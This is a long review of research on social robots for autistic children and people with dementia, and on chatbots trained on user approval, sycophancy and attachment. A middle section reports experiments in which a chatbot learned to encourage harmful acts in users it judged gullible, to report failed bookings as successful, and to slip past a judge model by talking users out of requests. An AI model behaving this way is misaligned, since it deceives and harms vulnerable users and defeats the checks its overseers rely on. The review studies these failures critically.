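*A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy* (Rakhymbayeva, Amirova and Sandygulova, 2021) summarises a 2018 study by Scassellati and colleagues in which the robot adapted by itself. Twelve autistic children played six games at home with Jibo, a tabletop robot, for 30 minutes a day over a month. Jibo set the difficulty from each child's past performance, and a caregiver took part in each session. The children stayed engaged throughout and interacted better with their caregivers.

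Parents would want this outcome, since the improvement was with a person. But the study had no comparison group, and a later review, *The use of social robots with children and young people*, rates the study's quality as weak. The month also included daily play with a caregiver, which could have helped without a robot or with a robot that never changed the difficulty. The children were 6 to 12 years old and had IQs above 70.

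The same review lists joint attention among the skills that improved in the home study, but controlled studies have been less encouraging. *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* describes a trial by Zheng and colleagues in which NAO gave nine autistic children prompts for joint attention while 11 others were on a waiting list. The differences in improvement between the groups were small and not statistically significant. *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* cites another trial in which adding a robot to standard therapy helped children make requests and start social interactions, but did not improve joint attention. These two trials and the Romanian results make it doubtful that practice with a robot reliably teaches children to share attention with people.

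Rakhymbayeva and colleagues also ran their own study with 11 autistic children, some of whom had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as well, in a rehabilitation centre in Kazakhstan. A therapist chose each child's activities from a library of songs, dances, stories and games, and changed them from session to session. The children stayed engaged, and were more engaged when the activities were familiar. A robot that learned from engagement could therefore come to repeat what a child already knows.

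### Comparing an adaptive robot with a fixed one

Trials can test quite different things under the name of robot therapy.

| Comparison | What a difference would show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robot or waiting list | The robot sessions as a whole help, including the attention of adults | Zheng and colleagues |
| Robot or human, with the same exercises | It matters who the partner is | David and colleagues, first trial |
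| Therapy with or without a robot | Adding the robot matters | Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues |
| Adaptive robot or the same robot held fixed | Adaptation matters | The diabetes study described below comes closest |

The last comparison matters most for setting limits. Forbidding adaptation doesn't reduce what a child learns if a fixed robot teaches as well as an adaptive one. If the adaptive robot teaches better, designers need to know how much learning a child would lose under a strict limit.

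The closest example is a Dutch trial of 28 children with diabetes, aged 7 to 14, reviewed in *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh, 2019). The children were not, as a group, autistic or cognitively impaired. Nine played a diabetes quiz with a "personal" NAO robot, which used the child's name, mentioned a favourite activity, lit its eyes in the child's favourite colour and asked whether the child wanted to keep playing. Eight played with a neutral NAO, and 11 had neither robot nor quiz. A human operator helped to personalise the robot, so the trial tested personalisation but not a system that learns by itself.

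Children who played with either robot learned more about diabetes than those who had no robot. Children with the personal robot played more rounds in the third session than those with the neutral one, and more of them chose to have a fourth session. They also smiled at the robot more and felt more in control of their actions. Robinson and colleagues report no difference in knowledge between the two robots, although they note under their table that the original paper did not report this comparison. The study is tiny, but it shows why researchers have to measure learning separately from engagement.

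Another small experiment in the review tested whether it matters that a robot responds to an autistic child. A robot or an adult imitated the child in one 80-second period of play and did not in another. The children looked more at the robot than at the adult, but imitation made no significant difference. The periods were too short to provide much evidence about a robot that adapts over weeks.

A proper trial would give every child the same robot, games and number of sessions, and vary only the rule that sets the difficulty. In one group, the robot would adjust the level as the child played. In another, a therapist would choose a level after an initial test and the robot would keep to it. In a third, a therapist could review the level once a week. If weekly review worked as well as continuous adjustment, there would be little reason to let the robot learn by itself.

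A "yoked" design gives a more exact comparison. Each child in the fixed group gets the sequence of levels that the robot chose for a child in the adaptive group. Both groups then see the same mixture of easy and hard games, but the levels depend on the child's own performance only in the adaptive group, which isolates the effect of matching the level to the child. Researchers would knowingly be giving some children games that are too hard, so they would need a rule for stopping, such as Kiwi's cap on mistakes.

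A trial in which every child used both versions in turn would need fewer children, but what they learned from the first version would affect how they did with the second. The switch could also upset an autistic child who expects the robot to behave as it did the week before.

Such trials would have to be much larger than the existing ones. By a common rule of thumb, the number of children needed in each group is

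n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations, and the trial has an 80 per cent chance of finding it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A difference of 0.5 requires 64 children in each group, and a difference of 0.3 requires about 178. The first Romanian trial had about 35 in each. Since adaptation is only one part of what a robot does, its effect is likely to be smaller than that of the whole treatment. Researchers might therefore need several clinics or schools to share one protocol.

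### People with dementia

People with dementia need separate trials. Robinson and colleagues searched for randomised trials of social robots up to November 2018 and found 27, 12 of which examined cognitive or psychological functioning in older adults. One of the robots tested most often across the review was PARO, a companion robot shaped like a harp seal that does not hold conversations.

No robot in the 27 trials changed what it said in response to a participant's speech. The trials therefore provide no evidence about robots like the one described earlier, which uses a stored profile to talk with people in dementia care about their past. Evidence that someone enjoys a robot seal would not show that it is safe for a talking robot to store what worries them and choose its words accordingly.

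More recent work on aged care offers design advice that still needs testing. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, recommend short, repeatable cues over complex dialogue. They would let a robot adjust, for example, how closely it approaches or when it gives a prompt, provided people can review, pause or reset the changes. They also want evaluations to measure safety events, false alarms, staff workload and recovery time after faults.

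A trial in a care home could underestimate the risk of using the same robot in a private home. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that care homes usually have staff on site, while people in private homes may go a long time between visits from carers. If a robot starts prompting someone too often, care home staff may notice the same day, but in a private home the mistake could continue until the next visit.

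### Distress, reliance and effects after the robot leaves

Trials of therapy robots concentrate on benefits, and the main results of the Romanian trials concern skills, symptoms and engagement. The equipment in the first trial could also have provided some information about distress. Billing and colleagues describe five cameras and software that tracked gaze, movement and facial expression, and Matu says the system could detect when a child moved away from the table. Researchers could have counted how often children tried to leave and compared the two groups.

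An American trial by Srinivasan and colleagues, which Robinson and colleagues summarise, assigned 36 autistic children to games with robots, singing and movement games led by a person, or tabletop activities, for 32 sessions over eight weeks. Children in the robot group showed more negative emotion and less interest than those doing tabletop activities, and their positive emotion declined between the early and late sessions. They paid more attention to people than the tabletop group did but spoke to them less. *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* reports that joint attention improved in both of the other groups but not in the robot group. It cautions that the robot's physical limits made its games different from the human-led ones, so the robot itself may not explain these results. A person controlled the robot, so the results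 are not evidence of harm from automatic adaptation.

Improvement with a robot is of limited use if a child cannot carry it over to people. The Dutch trial's evidence on this is mixed. Parents saw a benefit in daily life, but teachers did not, and the two groups who had Pivotal Response Treatment did not differ in how often children spontaneously started an interaction with a therapist. Rakhymbayeva and colleagues cite a related analysis of the robot sessions, in which children paid increasing attention to their parent over the 20 sessions, while their attention to the robot stayed the same. This suggests that the robot did not draw the children away from their parents. But the parents were in the room and the therapist brought them into the activity, so the same may not happen when a child uses a robot alone.

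The Dutch trial is also one of the few with a follow-up after the robot had gone. The advantage in parents' ratings remained three months later, which is some evidence that the children did not need the robot to keep what they had learned. Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues found no significant difference in parents' stress between the groups, but they did not measure the children's distress or whether the children missed the robot or relied on it. Only six of the 27 trials that Robinson and colleagues reviewed had any follow-up, and the longest was 12 weeks.

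Researchers could test for reliance fairly easily by giving a child the same task with and without the robot and measuring how much help the child needs each time. If the child needs less help each month with the robot but as much as ever without it, the child is learning to use the robot rather than learning the skill. Repeating the test after the robot is taken away would show whether the child recovers.

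Even with better measurement, small trials would still be poor at finding uncommon harms. If 35 children use a robot and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 8 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To find rarer harms, developers will have to keep recording harms after a trial, when many more children use the robot and fewer therapists are watching.

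## What happens when a system learns from user approval

Kiwi's reward came from how a child did at the games. Chatbot developers often have no such measure, because a conversation about loneliness or a bad day at school has no right answer to check against. They have plenty of data on how users react, such as thumbs-up ratings, return visits and time spent. If training rewards these reactions, a system can raise its score by serving users better, but also by flattering them, hiding its mistakes or making it hard for them to leave, and developers can't tell which from the score alone.

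### Approval, return visits and time spent

A thumbs-up records a user's immediate opinion of an answer, so it misses harm that appears a month later. Return visits cover a longer period, but someone who comes back because the system helped counts the same as someone who can no longer manage without it. Time spent is an even worse measure, because a muddled explanation takes longer than a clear one.

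*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommendation system whose developers compared rewards based on predicted user reactions with rewards based on real ones. Training on real reactions increased time in the app by about 0.3 per cent and watch time by 0.6 per cent, slightly more than training on predictions did. The developers argue that real reactions leave less room for reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its score. Using real reactions avoids the prediction model's mistakes, but the system would still be rewarded for keeping a child watching past bedtime.

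A Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database reports that smaller companies market companion apps to younger users for entertainment, role-play and therapy, and have openly embraced "optimizing for engagement".

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of what rewarding approval can do. They used simulated users, programs that play a person, because repeated training on real people would have been costly and, in these settings, ethically doubtful. In the setting most relevant here, a chatbot acts as therapist to people with one of twelve problems, including drinking, gambling, theft and violence. Training repeats four steps:

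1. The software picks an opening that another language model has written. It contains a profile of the user, labelled as the chatbot's memory, and a message asking for help.
2. The chatbot, a small model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replies once.
3. A second copy of the same model plays the user and rates the reply from 1 to 10.
4. The software treats the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. It then updates the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

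In the first experiments, every simulated user approved of a therapist who endorsed what the user wanted to do. The chatbot gave safe advice at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft.

Similar problems appeared in three other settings. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and gave poor ratings when told about it. It also learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with political opinions however extreme.

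### Selective treatment of susceptible users

Because many people would not approve of a therapist encouraging them to steal, Williams and colleagues divided users of a therapy chatbot into "gameable" users, who approved of harmful encouragement, and others, who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies while responding appropriately to everyone else.

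The paper shows the rates of harm for this run in a bar graph, without printed figures. The researchers add in a blog post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that gameable users received about as much harmful advice when they were 2 per cent of the population as when they were a larger share. Carroll says in a talk on the work, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, that the chatbot treated the other 98 per cent much as it had before training.

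Williams and colleagues report rates for a harder version in which half the users were gameable. Both kinds of user began with identical information, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others, so its mistakes also affected people who would not have approved.

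In the 2 per cent run, the chatbot relied on the profile. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. When Mateo is open to feedback about his anger, the chatbot offers to explore its causes with him. When he believes the chatbot's advice is infallible, it tells him that his staff are incompetent and that his wife should be more submissive.

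The instructions for writing gameable users described them as "gullible/overdependent on the chatbot therapist" and easily convinced. These users were not simulations of autistic people or people with cognitive impairments, and the experiment gives no reason to think that either group would approve of harmful advice. It shows what can happen if some users do approve of such advice and the system can recognise those users.

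A chatbot can learn to recognise gameable users without a label such as "gullible". In another variation, the only difference between the profiles was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles described users' gullibility, perhaps because those descriptions had made it more careful. A system could therefore pick up on any trait that goes with approval of bad advice, such as a way of phrasing questions or the mention of a diagnosis.

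A simple calculation shows why recognition matters so much. Let p be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the chatbot can observe. Suppose a harmful reply gains g rating points from a gameable user and loses k points from anyone else. It raises the average score only if

p × g > (1 − p) × k

If the chatbot cannot tell users apart, p is 0.02 and g has to be more than 49 times k. If the profile raises p to 0.9, g only has to be more than a ninth of k. Being rare therefore gives susceptible users little protection once a system can recognise them. The blog post adds that the number of examples probably matters more than the percentage. In a service with ten million users, 2 per cent is 200,000 people.

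### Why the remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by continuing the chatbot's safety training. In each round they added examples of safe and unsafe replies from existing collections, and these made up to 75 per cent of the training data. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even though the chatbot did better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so ordinary tests can miss harm of this kind. A likely reason is that the examples were general, and the chatbot could learn from them how to answer an ordinary question while still learning from the ratings how to answer a gameable user.

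The other remedy was to use a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify and remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but it failed in different ways in different settings.

In the therapy setting, the judge flagged most of the harmful replies. But among the replies it allowed, the slightly more indulgent ones earned better ratings, and the chatbot became more indulgent than any example it had trained on. By the end, the judge was rejecting almost all the therapy conversations. A developer could therefore remove every harmful example and still teach harmful behaviour if the remaining ratings consistently favour the slightly worse reply.

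In the booking setting, the judge caught the false confirmations, and the chatbot stopped making them but learned to talk users out of booking. When one user asked for film festival tickets, the chatbot suggested that reading subtitles for several films might be tiring and that a shorter film would be a better start. The judge often missed such replies, even though its input showed that the booking tool had failed and its instructions were to treat hiding an error as deception. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one way of misleading users doesn't remove the reward for misleading them. If a robot talks someone with memory loss out of a visit they asked it to arrange, they may not remember that the robot raised the doubts.

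### How realistic the feedback was

The researchers wrote approval of bad advice into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would approve of such advice. Some of the other settings were artificial too. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took up a harmful habit on the chatbot's advice had a good experience.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to give such feedback. They expect one because people like to hear that they are right, rate an answer before its consequences appear, and often cannot see what the system did. Some users may also reward harmful behaviour on purpose. The researchers also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led a model to mislead the people who rated it.

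This reply makes it plausible that real feedback could teach a system to harm only some users, but how often this would happen remains unclear. In the simulation, the software scored every conversation, and for gameable users approval consistently favoured harmful replies. Real ratings are much rarer, and users give them for various reasons. Companies also train for other goals, which may weaken the effect. But a real companion chatbot may have far more information about its users than a short profile contains.

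### Training on real reactions

Meta has since tested this kind of training on real users of its chatbot, Meta AI, who can attach a heart emoji to replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get one and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million messages from users.

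| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version of Han and colleagues' chatbot that gained 28 per cent more hearts also lost the most helpfulness, and safety scores fell in both trained versions. Han and colleagues nevertheless say in their introduction that the chatbot remained helpful and safe. The model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. A child may need a chatbot to refuse some requests and correct mistakes.

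The chatbot became more cheerful and began saying goodbye for no reason, because it was rewarded with hearts, which people often give at the end of a pleasant conversation. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Rewarding it for time spent would probably have encouraged it to prolong conversations instead. The choice of signal therefore affects what goes wrong, and designers cannot assume that every chatbot trained on approval will try to keep people talking.

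Hearts were still linked to return visits. New users whose share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where emotional bonds are most likely to matter. Han and colleagues did not report whether the chatbot treated susceptible users differently, so the trial neither confirms nor rules out the selective harm that Williams and colleagues found.

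### How feedback and grading rules teach agreement

Sycophancy is researchers' term for undue agreement or flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a failure only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt. For example, a tutor that confirms a child's correct sum is being helpful.

Researchers found that human feedback favours agreement less than many people assume. In three collections of ratings, people preferred the more agreeable of two replies only slightly more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies, it rose to 23.4 points for replies to mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, a collection of ratings from five countries, people slightly preferred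 the less agreeable reply to such claims. The risk therefore depends on who gives the ratings and what the conversation is about.

Models can still learn to agree inappropriately when an AI judge replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Its rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained some copies of a small model on rules that favoured the value and others on rules that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for the second. The gap for supportiveness was six percentage points.

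The researchers had chosen these values because the values seemed likely to encourage agreement, and 20 values picked at random had mixed effects. Still, designers naturally want a companion for a lonely or anxious person to be supportive and empathetic. The grading rules for such a companion should state that correcting the user can be supportive.

### Memory and agreement without retraining

Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. A profile or earlier conversation changes only the context, the text the model receives with a question. Context can make a chatbot more agreeable to a user even if nobody has trained it on that user's approval.

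Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this by giving 14 models the same questions with different text in front. The weights stayed the same throughout.

| Text before the question | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile that matches the user | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
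| Long technical conversation alone | −1.45 |

Length alone was therefore not the cause. A profile of a different person made little difference, although a long conversation with a different person increased agreement. The matching profile affected all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users and profiles were synthetic, so these figures do not show how often the problem occurs in practice.

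For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations in which 38 American college students took their everyday questions to a chatbot, sending an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models either these conversations or a memory profile based on them, asked for advice on personal conflicts, and counted how often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking. Memory profiles increased this kind of agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so memory does not have to make a model more agreeable. Some models also became more agreeable after long synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, whereas the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave technical text did not.

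Neither study tested children, autistic people or people with cognitive impairments, but one of their concerns applies directly to dementia. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant with persistent memory will confirm a plausible event that its records do not contain. A robot that talks with someone with dementia about their past could confirm a family visit that never happened, then store the conversation as evidence of it.

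A system's behaviour can also depend on both its weights and its context. In the Williams experiment, training taught the chatbot to respond harmfully when it was given certain user profiles. Deleting one person's profile might stop the harm to that person, but the model could still respond harmfully to the next user with a similar profile. Removing the behaviour would take a rollback or further training. If a system agrees with a user because of context alone, changing what it retrieves may be enough to stop it.

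### Choosing a reward

A safer reward measures what the system is supposed to achieve and does not change just because the user is pleased. For example, a tutoring robot's reward could depend on what a child can do without help a week later. But such results are few and arrive late. Kiwi learned slowly even with a result after every game. A robot that waited a week for each result would learn very little about one child, so a teacher or therapist would have to make more of the adjustments.

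Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that some requirements should not be part of a weighted total. If safety and approval each have a weight of 0.3, a reply that loses one point for safety and gains two for approval scores 0.3 points higher overall. If every reply must meet a safety standard before its approval counts, approval cannot make up for failing that standard. Han and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. But a standard works only if the system can detect when a reply falls short. The judge in the booking experiment often could not, which is a reason for rules that exclude approval from the reward altogether.

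Designers can still use disapproval without making it part of the reward, just as signs of frustration could trigger a break. A child's thumbs-down could end an activity or alert a therapist. Using it as a penalty is riskier because the system may learn to hide errors, as the booking chatbot did to avoid bad ratings.

A better reward will not prevent a system from agreeing with users because of information in its context, such as a user profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for correction. For example, a care robot could use a resident's profile to choose music, but rely only on the medication record when the resident insists that they have already taken their tablets.

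## How attachment and dependence develop

People can grow fond of a robot or chatbot even if nobody has trained it to win their approval, as children did with Kiwi. Such a bond may be harmless, so it helps to distinguish it from reliance and dependence.

| Term | Meaning | How researchers can measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | An emotional bond with a system | Sadness when contact ends; choosing the familiar system over an equally capable stranger | A child misses a robot for a few days after giving it back |
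| Reliance | Using a system for help or advice | Acting on its advice; doing a task with and without it | A person with memory loss uses a robot's reminders |
| Dependence | Continued seeking or need of a system when its benefit has faded or it displaces other goods | Wanting it more while enjoying it less; lost sleep, schoolwork or time with people | A teenager stays up late with a chatbot they no longer enjoy |

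In these examples, neither the child nor the person with memory loss is harmed. Zhao and McEwen (2025) went back to 19 families who had tried out a reading robot in 2021. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18 of the families still had the robot, although the children had outgrown its lessons. The families kept it charged, displayed it and included it in new routines, which suggests that they were fond of it, but not that they needed it.

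Psychologists often use "attachment" in a stricter sense. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) reserves the word for a relationship in which a person turns to a particular figure for comfort under threat and uses that figure as a secure base for exploring. In an "affective social bond", by contrast, the person prefers this partner to an available alternative, and the partner measurably affects the person's bodily state, for example by reducing a stress response. Liking a robot, trusting it or spending hours with it is not enough to establish either relationship. Khan and Blagrove agree with an earlier review that no current human-robot relationship qualifies as attachment in the strict sense. The studies below use the word in the looser sense given in the table.

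### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how these bonds develop over time. They recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population by age, gender and race, and had them talk with an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned how strongly each person's AI sought a relationship, whether the conversations covered personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence.

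An AI shows relationship-seeking behaviour when it invites a social bond with the user. In this trial, the behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and expressions of personal investment in the user.

To vary this behaviour precisely, the researchers altered the inner workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues trained one more list of numbers, a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies. Adding the vector at one layer makes warm, personal replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold, formal ones more likely:

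new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The five versions of the AI had λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model behaves as it normally would.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through, models that followed written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

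Steering also raised the model's sycophancy score, from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the effects on users may therefore come from flattery rather than warmth.

### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

The table compares people whose AI sought a relationship (λ above 0) with people whose AI avoided one (λ below 0). All scales run from 0 to 100.

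| What participants reported | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.40 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.44 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
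| The AI was more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |

Kirk and colleagues used sadness at parting, or separation distress, as their main measure of attachment. It rose by about two points a week across all versions of the AI, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. However, most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the approaching end rather than a steadily growing bond. Meanwhile, the novelty wore off. The relationship-seeking AI scored 11 points higher for being engaging in the first session but only 4 points higher in the twentieth. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed.

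People became most attached to the AI when its relationship-seeking was moderate (λ = 0.5). Attachment was lower at λ = 1, possibly because the AI's displays of feeling put people off. A rule that banned only extreme warmth could therefore still allow the level that produces the most attachment. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to about λ = 0.28, and relationship-seeking had increased since 2023 among the 100 models tested. Training on approval could push models further in this direction, since people also rated the moderate version most highly.

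Discussing personal matters rather than policy also raised reliance, by 8.61 points, about three times as much as the relationship-seeking manner did. The gap widened over the month.

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44 per cent did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session.

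Kirk and colleagues also classified people by whether they had come to like and want the AI more or less. They treated wanting it more while liking it less as a signal that dependence was forming, and 23.0 per cent of people showed this pattern. Another 45.2 per cent liked and wanted it more, 18.1 per cent liked and wanted it less, and 13.8 per cent liked it more but wanted it less.

The 23.0 per cent covers everyone, including people with the coldest AI. To estimate what relationship-seeking added, the researchers calculated how many people would have to use such an AI, rather than a relationship-avoiding one, for one additional person to show the pattern:

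number of people = 1 / (risk with relationship-seeking AI − risk with relationship-avoiding AI)

There was one extra case per 23 people exposed to a relationship-seeking AI, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies risks of roughly 25 per cent with a relationship-seeking AI and 21 per cent with a relationship-avoiding one, so the pattern was common with both. The effect was larger when the relationship-seeking AI also discussed personal matters, with one extra case per 11 people compared with a relationship-avoiding AI that discussed policy.

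These figures include everyone whose sadness rose and whose liking fell, even slightly, so they are not a count of people who had become dependent. The researchers paid people to attend, so attendance does not show how much they wanted to talk. The reported results also do not cover time taken from sleep, work or friends.

The researchers detected no lasting benefit from the relationship-seeking AI. People felt slightly better straight after talking with it than after talking with the colder AI, but this advantage shrank over the month. Questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and wellbeing showed no significant difference at the end. The confidence intervals rule out substantial average harm and any average benefit larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation, but a few people could still have been harmed.

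People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Comparison with the single-session study suggests that this was because discussing policy helped, not because discussing personal matters did harm.

### What memory added

Half of the participants in the month-long trial had an AI with persistent memory. Another model summarised each conversation, and the AI received the summaries with instructions to use them. People noticed the difference, rating the AI's memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had persistent memory and 33.0 when it had none.

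The AI's memory mostly had no detectable effect on attachment, and it did not make the AI more likeable, engaging or helpful. It did make the AI seem more like a friend, by 2.98 points, about a fifth of the effect of a relationship-seeking manner. It also made the AI seem more conscious, by 4.53 points.

A warm manner may make an AI seem to remember its user even when it doesn't. People whose AI remembered nothing still rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points more personalised than the others. Switching off memory, as some proposed laws would do by default, might therefore prevent less attachment than changing how a system talks. But the trial only tested memory in the form of summaries of short conversations over one month. A companion that has stored what a child confided over years could have a stronger effect.

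### Children and teenagers

Kirk and colleagues studied adults from the general population, and children may respond differently. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two written conversations between a student and a chatbot to 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and one parent of each. The student was upset because classmates had ignored their ideas. In one conversation, a "relational" chatbot said it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, a "transparent" chatbot pointed out that AI has no feelings and talked about what students generally experience.

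Of the adolescents who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 66.8 per cent chose the relational one and 13.8 per cent the transparent one. The figures for parents were 53.4 and 28.8 per cent. Adolescents rated the relational chatbot as emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) and trusted it slightly more. They also rated it somewhat more helpful, but that difference was not statistically significant. Making a chatbot less like a friend might therefore not make it much less useful.

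The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents reported worse family relationships. This could mean that lonely or anxious teenagers are most drawn to the style that invites a bond. But the adolescents only read the conversations, so the experiment measured first impressions, not attachment. The chatbot's style was also not the only difference between the conversations, since the student's day was "awful" in the relational version and "wasn't good" in the transparent one.

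*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a survey of everyday AI use among 970 French people aged 11 to 17. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14 per cent confided in it. Among users of AI companions, 59 per cent said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45 per cent of general-purpose chatbot users. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38 per cent of everyone surveyed. This does not show that companions make teenagers unhappy, because unhappy teenagers may seek them out. Most teenagers who knew the technology saw some benefit in it, but they used it mainly for practical things such as schoolwork.

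The most serious reports concern individual teenagers. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of intensive use of a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk with AI characters. A lawsuit alleges that the service's design encouraged emotional dependency. A single case cannot establish how often such use leads to harm.

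Young children can bond with a robot quickly. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), many children formed a connection with a robot that stayed in their home for one week. Parents thought some connection helped the children use the robot. One father worried about the effects of a whole year with the robot, and about what would happen when that relationship ended. The study was too short to address his concerns.

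### Autistic users and people with cognitive impairments

Research with autistic users has measured engagement and skills far more often than dependence. Rakhymbayeva and colleagues review a British study in which six autistic children played with Aibo, a robot dog, once a week for up to ten sessions. Every child made progress in at least one of play, reasoning and emotional expression. Children may well benefit from a robot they are fond of, but a study like this cannot show whether the fondness helped or whether the children would cope without the robot.

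Yang and colleagues cite research in which children with neurological disorders readily treated robots as human and formed strong bonds with them, which is evidence of attachment rather than dependence. Kim and colleagues' study included only 15 adolescents with an autism diagnosis, too few to show whether autistic teenagers respond differently to a relational chatbot. The clearest warning about dependence is still the concern raised in the study of autistic ChatGPT users described earlier, that users might lose the ability to start tasks without it.

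In WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; ‘simulated love is never love’*, a co-founder of RoboKind says the company is sensitive to the risk of children becoming too attached to Milo, its robot for autistic children. RoboKind recommends 30-minute sessions three to five times a week, partly so that children transfer what they learn to real life. This limit is plausible, but the article gives no evidence that it is safer than any other.

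Time spent is a particularly poor measure of dependence in autistic users, because a child with a strong interest in robots may spend hours with one and be content. Better signs would be whether the child still sleeps, eats and sees other people as before, and what happens when the robot is unavailable.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides little guidance on dementia or intellectual disability. Participants had to pass attention checks and answer online questionnaires for a month, which many people with either condition would find difficult. Someone who does not remember this week's conversations cannot say whether they miss them. Carers might have to look for other signs, such as the person searching for the robot, repeatedly asking where it is or refusing help from people.

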